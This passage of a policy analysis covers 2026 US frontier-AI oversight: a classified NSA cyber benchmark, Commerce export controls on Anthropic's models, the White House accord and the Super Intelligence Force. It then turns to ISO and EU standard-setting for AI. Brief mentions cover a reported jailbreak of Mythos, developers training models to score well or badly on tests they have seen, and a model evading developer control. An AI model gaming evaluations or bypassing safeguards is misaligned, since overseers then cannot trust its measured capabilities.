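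The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order leaves the definition to the classified process, although officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

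Testing before release predated the order. The Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency. The order added an official status for some models and let the head of the NSA award it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST.

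The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### From the export controls to the accord

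| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
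| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the voluntary framework but do not publish it |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force |

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, the consumer version of Mythos. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had disabled both models for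 all customers by midnight, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality that quickly.

Accounts of the reason for the letter differ. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning that it had bypassed the model's safety restrictions. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which relays this account, the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and Anthropic had declined. The Wall Street Journal traced the letter to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A source told Albergotti (2026), for *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected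 that a China-linked group had used Mythos. All of these could be true, but Anthropic had to comply without knowing which mattered most. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips, usually to stop an exporter from supplying particular customers in China. They suit an emergency because they take effect at once, without notice and comment. However, the provisions Lutnick cited fit this case awkwardly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog observes that one concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other lets an agency place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That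 seems a better fit, though according to the essay, Anthropic might have escaped the controls under an exception for widely disseminated software.

Commerce later let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted 18 days from start to finish. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). So the government could take a leading model off the market with less internal procedure than its order required for deciding whether a model was "covered".

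OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, gives this account and reports that officials finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask what was in it.

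In the accord of 29 September, by contrast, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on how the companies would police themselves. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits" and that Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so a company that skipped an audit would break its promise to the President without breaking the law. Breaking that promise may still matter to a company that expects to need the President's approval for its next model.

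### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump used social media to announce a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Congress did not create the force. Its known founding document is a charter that Politico obtained and the Croatian news site N1 summarised in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Like an executive order, a charter cannot give officials powers over companies that no statute provides. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

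The force's leaders all have other jobs. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Members come from the NSA, the health department and elsewhere. The investor David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers. The White House has released few details, and it is unclear whether the force has a budget or any full-time staff.

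The force's stated job is to make recommendations. It has 120 days to report on subjects including the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Counted from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend it or hand the work to another agency. Under its charter, the force would also examine whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal the force would review current law and explore what Congress might do. It also reports that Trump had not said what powers the force would have.

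The force may have more influence than its charter suggests, because several of its members have legal powers in their own offices. If Ferguson, acting for the force, asked a developer about its testing, the developer would know that he also heads an agency that can investigate it.

Since October the administration has shown more interest in checking companies' claims. Kupor said in an interview on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

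The Justice Department then created its own task force through a memorandum dated 13 October and released on 5 November. The task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Developers' lawyers will want to know what prosecutors regard as good compliance. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress will start investigating technology companies' conduct over the past two years.

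### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets a standard that a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access to the model, and tells the company when it may release the model to the public. The Center considers the controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. It also worries about favouritism, because without published rules officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down its Democratic counterpart.

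Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum share some of these concerns. The libertarian Cato Institute considered it troubling for the rule of law that so few facts about the export controls were known, and wanted Congress to pass a framework for AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually extend to other developers.

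The administration's answer is in the order, which offers developers a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement. This describes the law correctly, since a developer commits no offence by releasing a model without asking whether it is covered. The Center calls the export controls "a stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, but Commerce acted under a different law, which the order did not change. The Center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

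Under the order alone, a developer that refused review would lose some influence over who receives its model early, and perhaps some help with security. It would gain up to 30 days and avoid questions about its model's architecture, training data and safety testing, which the Research Service expects to be probing. If there were no other consequences, a developer in a close race with its rivals might well refuse.

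Anthropic's experience changes that calculation. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, the company turned down an informal request and then lost two products worldwide for eighteen days. OpenAI accepted a similar request two weeks later and had a restricted launch for twelve days. That is only six days shorter, but OpenAI could keep serving its selected partners throughout, and its other customers had not yet built anything on the new model. Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using, and it did not know on 12 June that the controls would end within the month.

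This is still weak evidence about the framework. In June officials had not finished writing it, so Anthropic could not have refused to join. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its contract with the War Department or its own worries about hacking. The government also has a reason not to carry out the threat again. As Axios noted, cutting off a model so abruptly may lead foreign governments and companies to avoid depending on American AI, which is the opposite of what the administration wants.

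Even so, a cautious developer would probably plan as though the 30 days were compulsory. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that time. The carmakers in Parrillo's study reasoned the same way.

The federal scheme is more favourable to developers than a licence in one respect. A company that needs a licence must wait for approval, whereas an AI developer may release its model unless the government acts to stop it, even if officials are slow or undecided. In other respects a developer might prefer a licence, because a licensing statute would normally tell it what to prove, how long the decision could take and where to appeal. The government has published none of these for the federal scheme. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of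 the pressure on a developer whose model is very good at hacking, but it makes the scheme sound more orderly than it is.

The pressure to take part also varies between companies. A company with many foreign customers has a great deal to lose from export controls. One that publishes its model for anyone to download might have less to fear, since officials could hardly recall the copies. The Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

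### Challenging a decision in court

A developer that objected to a "covered" designation would have trouble challenging it in court. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. That clause does not prevent a lawsuit based on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts usually review an agency's decision under that Act only if it has legal consequences. A designation formally has none, because the developer can ignore it. A judge might still find that it is binding in practice, as the court did with the EPA's guidance in *Appalachian Power*. The developer would then have to show that the NSA had misjudged its model on a benchmark whose contents are classified.

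The export controls did have legal consequences, and one company sued over them. Legion, a San Jose firm that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and had some Canadian developers working from Canada. In late June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because it could not win back the ground it lost to competitors while the models were unavailable. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

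The court never answered him because Legion dropped its claims days after news broke that Commerce had withdrawn the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Courts sometimes rule on a short-lived order even after it ends, if the government is likely to repeat it, but a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once it has its tools back.

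Legion might have lost anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes the reach of export law over AI models as unsettled, and Legion's case ended without settling it.

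Anthropic was better placed to sue but did not join the case, and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It did go to court when the government moved to put it on a supply-chain blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude its models, and in October the company asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer can apparently fight the government in court and stay in business, but litigation takes months, which makes it a poor remedy for a delay of a few weeks.

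### What needs to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. Its tasks may include working attacks on real software, which criminals could copy. A hostile government could use a published threshold to identify the models most worth stealing. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen, which would make its scores a poor measure of what it could do.

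These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold, but hardly to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, which official makes the decision or what a hospital must do to qualify as a trusted partner. Secrecy also creates a security risk, since the Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

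The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark will stay classified and proposes two ways to make its results more trustworthy. It objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the War Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. They could find, for example, that a model had passed the threshold only because its testers had given it unrealistic help. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

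The centres do not depend on money from AI developers, which removes one conflict of interest. But they depend on the government, and several work for the War Department, whose own agency makes the designation. They would be good at catching technical errors but less able to resist a political decision. The extra step would also take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts with the department.

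It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small electricity company could then see whether it qualified and cite the relevant criterion if officials turned it down. This would partly address the Center's worry about favouritism, because a political party's national committee would have to show that it performed one of the listed functions. The criteria would not help a developer that received another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

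## Dividing the work with consensus standards organisations

Officials designed the White House's review scheme in about two months and have not published its terms. A standards committee would probably have taken years to do the same work, but delegates from every participating country could have read the drafts and objected. A frontier AI body has to decide which questions can wait for such a committee, and consider what happens to the committees if it answers everything itself.

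### How a committee reaches agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member for each country, usually a national standards body such as Britain's BSI. These members send experts to ISO's committees. ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Under their shared rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, a standard goes through six stages.

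| Stage | What happens | Usual time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start, and several must promise to send experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | No vote required |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft until they broadly agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | ISO's members vote; two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against | 12 weeks |
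| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text; the committee can sometimes skip this stage | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard and reviews it at least every five years | None |

Consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on an important point from any important group, after a real attempt to reconcile views. It does not require unanimity. Suppose a draft required developers to cut AI agents off from the internet during tests, and Japan's delegates objected that this made the tests unrealistic. The committee would have to address the objection, perhaps by allowing an exception for supervised tests. Japan could not block the standard alone, but it probably could if most developers shared its objection.

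The votes and comments would take about 40 weeks even if every vote succeeded the first time. Writing drafts and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO lets a committee choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from the project's approval to publication, and says a standard usually takes about three years. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the European Commission has proposed cutting this to four. Even on the four-year schedule, a committee that began a standard when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have finished in November 2026.

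### The American preference for consensus

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 nevertheless requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies when they carry out their policies, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

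OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how US federal agencies should work with voluntary consensus standards bodies. These bodies should be open to anyone affected, balance the interests involved, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. Agencies should send experts to the bodies' committees, but these experts should not dominate them. The policy saves the government the cost of writing standards that industry has already written, and lets suppliers sell the same product to the government and to everyone else.

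The policy would affect the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to consider whether an existing standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, would be enough. But the circular makes an exception for impractical standards, including those that are inadequate for an agency's needs. ISO/IEC 42001 contains little guidance on what to do if a model evades its developer's control, so the Under Secretary could easily justify writing something new.

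The policy restrains CAISI even less, because CAISI does not use its advice to regulate companies or buy products. The 1995 Act covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply if a state legislature later makes the advice binding. A drafter who wants CAISI to leave some of the work to the committees therefore has to write that requirement into CAISI's own statute.

### The crowding-out argument

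Suppose CAISI recommends a method for testing whether an agent stays within its instructions. Developers adopt it immediately because their customers already want evidence of safety. When an ISO committee takes up the same subject two years later, developers see little reason to pay their engineers to attend, so the committee has to write its standard without the people who know most about the subject. Meanwhile, other governments, which had no say in CAISI's method, write their own, and a developer that might have run one set of tests for the whole world has to run several.

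Official guidance on AI has sometimes come before consensus standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eleven months before ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. In autumn 2025, the European Commission was already consulting on guidance about reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), while the main standards for those systems were still unfinished.

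The best evidence that firms follow official guidance comes from cybersecurity. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, traces how NIST's voluntary 2014 Cybersecurity Framework gained force without a statute making it compulsory. In 2016, officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. In 2017, an executive order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to contractors and other companies. States including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah gave companies that followed it or similar standards a defence against data-breach lawsuits.

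Liu regards this as a success and wants the government to use its buying power to do the same for AI. Someone worried about crowding out might see it as a warning, because a voluntary document became the default for companies that had never agreed to it. But the committees still had work to do, even though firms built to the official guidance. NIST's framework referred readers to existing consensus standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, and ISO and the IEC later published a specification for writing frameworks of this kind. Ohio's law accepts the ISO/IEC 27000 family as well as NIST's framework.

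That result may depend on timing. ISO/IEC 27001 was already nine years old when NIST published its cybersecurity framework, so NIST could refer to an existing standard. An office writing about frontier models today often has no standard to refer to.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has relied on consensus standards far more heavily than the United States has. Since 1985 its product laws have usually stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards organisations. The Commission asks for a standard, the organisations write it, and the Commission reviews it. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

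The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards were due in April 2025, but in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that saved time partly by giving up some of the procedure for reaching consensus. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the enquiry vote could skip the final vote.

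The first harmonised standard arrived a year later. The Commission announced the reference to EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported, almost three and a half years after the request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard deals with one of the eight articles covered by the Commission's request.

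By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. Those for systems used in areas such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products such as toys from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, the amendment's stated reasons include the late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the EU was not backing down from the rules, only making sure companies had the tools to follow them.

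The EU also had other reasons to delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by large technology companies and concerns from Washington. Nobody can say whether the EU would have kept the original dates if JTC 21 had finished on time, but the missing standards made postponement much easier to defend. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

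The order of events in Europe does not fit the crowding-out argument well. The committee began work almost three years before May 2026, when the European Commission published its draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. In February 2026, the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance "to fill the gaps" left by the late standards. The official guidance was a response to the committee's slowness, and there is little sign that it caused the delay.

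### The code of practice

The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that concern frontier developers. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU chose a different kind of document for them.

The EU had independent experts, rather than its own officials or a consensus body, lead the writing of the general-purpose AI code of practice. The AI Office appointed the experts, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each and released the final text on 10 July 2025, after about ten months of work. They had to listen to objections but did not have to resolve them or win a vote, which is largely why they finished so much sooner than JTC 21.

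The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and commits their developers to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

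A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it must show in some other way that it meets them and can expect more requests for information. However, the code does not give a presumption of conformity, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the code and still broken the Act.

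The code already has its own guidance. One of the code's commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret that commitment, using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, and adds a detailed checklist. A compliance officer at a signatory might now work from a checklist for a code that explains an Act, although the European Parliament voted only on the Act.

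Requirements can get lost between these layers. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on the reporting of energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. In October 2026, she closed an inquiry into energy data by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives. If the code falls short of what legislators wanted, a company that follows it has little reason to notice.

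The code is formally temporary, because companies can rely on it only until a harmonised standard replaces it. But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, as amended in 2025, covers only high-risk systems, so nobody is writing a replacement under it. This is the nearest thing in Europe to crowding out, since developers have less reason to want a standard with each year they organise their work around the code. It also seems better than the likely alternative, in which frontier developers would have spent 2025 and 2026 waiting for a standard.

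### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", as a fallback if the standards organisations fail. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and the organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission also cannot act if a suitable standard already exists or is expected within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the text. A company that follows common specifications gets a presumption of conformity, while one that does not must show that its own solution is at least as good.

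JTC 21 missed its deadline, but the European Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance was easier to issue because it did not need the member states' vote, but it was worse for companies because it would not give them a presumption of conformity. An office that can choose between formal and informal instruments will often choose the informal one because it is easier, so a drafter might require the office to explain its choice.

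As a separate fallback for general-purpose models, the Act let the Commission impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office judged it inadequate. The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August. Companies that disliked the drafts still had a reason to help finish the code, because they knew throughout that binding rules might follow if it failed. An American office that invites companies to write standards, but can impose nothing if they do not, lacks that advantage.

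Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. (Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

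These powers make the code matter more. Before August, a company that ignored a commitment in the code risked mainly its reputation. Now the same failure could lead to a case under the Act. Companies that sign the code still face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents in November 2026. The code is voluntary, but enforcement has made it much closer to the guidance that Parrillo's interviewees felt they had to follow.

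### Whether experts leave and standards diverge

There is no good evidence that AI experts have left standards committees because officials published first, and the little evidence available suggests they have not. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member of JTC 21 wrote during the debate on postponement that the committee was still working and that the direction of its standards would not change. The writer also advises companies on the AI Act and so has an interest in their continuing to prepare. One member's account cannot show whether others have left, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish attendance figures that would show this.

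National and international texts have diverged, but official guidance does not seem to be the main cause. In the EU, the difference comes from legislation. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard and the Act treat risk differently. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 mostly manages risks to its own objectives, though it must also assess effects on other people. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hospital might accept rare errors by a diagnostic system as a business risk, even though those errors could harm patients. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to meet the Act's requirements, so a company that wants both an international certificate and a presumption of conformity in Europe may have to work with two standards.

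Elsewhere, Europe has continued to use international standards, even when a rival led the work. In November 2026, China's market regulator announced at a press conference that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. The announcement described the standard as an important basis for assessing compliance with European requirements. China has an obvious interest in presenting it that way, and adopting a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Still, the adoption is a small piece of evidence against the prediction that each region will write all its own standards.

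The claim that official texts come first is well supported. There is also good evidence from cybersecurity, and some from the European code, that firms build to those texts. The claim that committees then lose their experts is still a prediction. An office should take it seriously for subjects where few people have the necessary knowledge, because frontier developers employ most of those people and can send them to only so many meetings.

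### How American bodies try to feed the committees

An office can also write the first draft of a standard and leave the final text to a standards organisation. In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts for new standards. NIST picks a subject, asks the public what a standard should contain, publishes an outline for comment and writes a full draft. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation, whose committee can change anything in it. The first subjects included how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test and evaluate AI systems.

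A zero draft can shorten the preparation stage, in which a working group might otherwise spend a year producing its first text, but it cannot shorten the votes. It also lets people who can't afford to join a committee comment by emailing NIST. However, whoever writes the first draft has a large influence on the final standard. A committee that receives a well-organised forty-page draft from NIST will probably argue about the wording of its sections before asking whether it has the right ones. It is too early to judge whether the pilot works, because even on ISO's fastest track a standard takes eighteen months after a committee accepts the project.

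CAISI announced a similar approach to agents in February 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on security, including how an agent should prove its identity and what it may do on a person's behalf. Developers had already moved faster than government or the standards committees. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. Other companies adopted it, and a year later Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. If CAISI had deferred to the committees and waited for a consensus standard, developers would still have built to a specification that one company had written.

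The bills that would establish CAISI in law say little about consensus. The June draft of H.R. 9363, the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), refers to "standards, guidelines, and best practices" but never mentions consensus standards or the organisations that write them. The centre would help write these documents and assess whether the industry was adopting them and what the barriers were. These assessments could help it drop advice that nobody finds useful, or encourage it to push for adoption.

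The draft would require the director to consult AI developers and several federal departments before publishing any of these documents. The director would not have to consult security researchers, the public or hospitals that use the models. An ISO committee would at least have to consider these groups' objections if a national delegation raised them. A drafter could fix this omission by adding users and independent experts to the consultation duty, and by requiring the director to offer suitable documents to a consensus body.

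Two other proposals are more explicit about working with industry. The Great American AI Act draft would have the Energy Department and NIST form coalitions with friendly governments to promote "private sector-led standards adoption", according to FedScoop. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would bring companies and government experts together to write voluntary standards and would also create a coalition with allies, MeriTalk reported. The Great American AI Act draft would exclude China from its coalitions, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would do the same unless China met certain trade conditions. But China takes part in ISO's AI committee. If the coalitions wrote their own standards instead of preparing common positions for ISO, they would cause the same divergence that guidance would cause according to the crowding-out argument.

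### Who writes consensus standards and who can read them

The crowding-out argument depends on the assumption that committees deserve protection because they are more accountable than officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputes this for JTC 21. It complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for.

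The Observatory and the European Commission give figures that are hard to reconcile. The Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55 percent represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society, according to a summary of its report, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a survey by the committee's own group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Much of the difference may come from self-employed consultants with corporate clients, who could be classed as consultants in the Observatory's count and as independents in the survey. Membership may also have changed between the two counts, and the people who answer a survey about inclusiveness may not be typical. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without a public list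 of affiliations.

The Commission's defence of industry's role gives good reasons to include companies in writing standards, but letting them outnumber everyone else needs a separate argument. Technical standards require people who know how the products work, and companies will be the main users of the standards. The same defence, however, would justify letting drug companies write the rules for drug trials.

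Taking part in standards work is expensive because experts have to attend meetings for years, usually without pay from the standards organisation. A large developer can assign an engineer, but a trade union has to find the money. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 a year, and the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million. Those sums cover all their standards work, from toys to lifts to AI. The money does have some effect, since the union confederation leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, and the small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard. But the environmental organisation mostly follows the AI work, and all four still find the length and cost of the process a serious obstacle.

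The committee's secrecy is harder to defend. Its rules keep working documents inside the standards organisations. Experts who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. When the Observatory asked the Commission for agendas, minutes and affiliations, the Commission replied that it did not hold them, although several of its officials could log in to the online platform where the committee keeps its documents. For affiliations, the platform apparently showed only the national body that had appointed each expert. Even so, the case shows how a public body can lose track of public information by leaving the work to a private one.

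European courts have started to treat this as a problem. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards organisations write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and the standards organisations sold them. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

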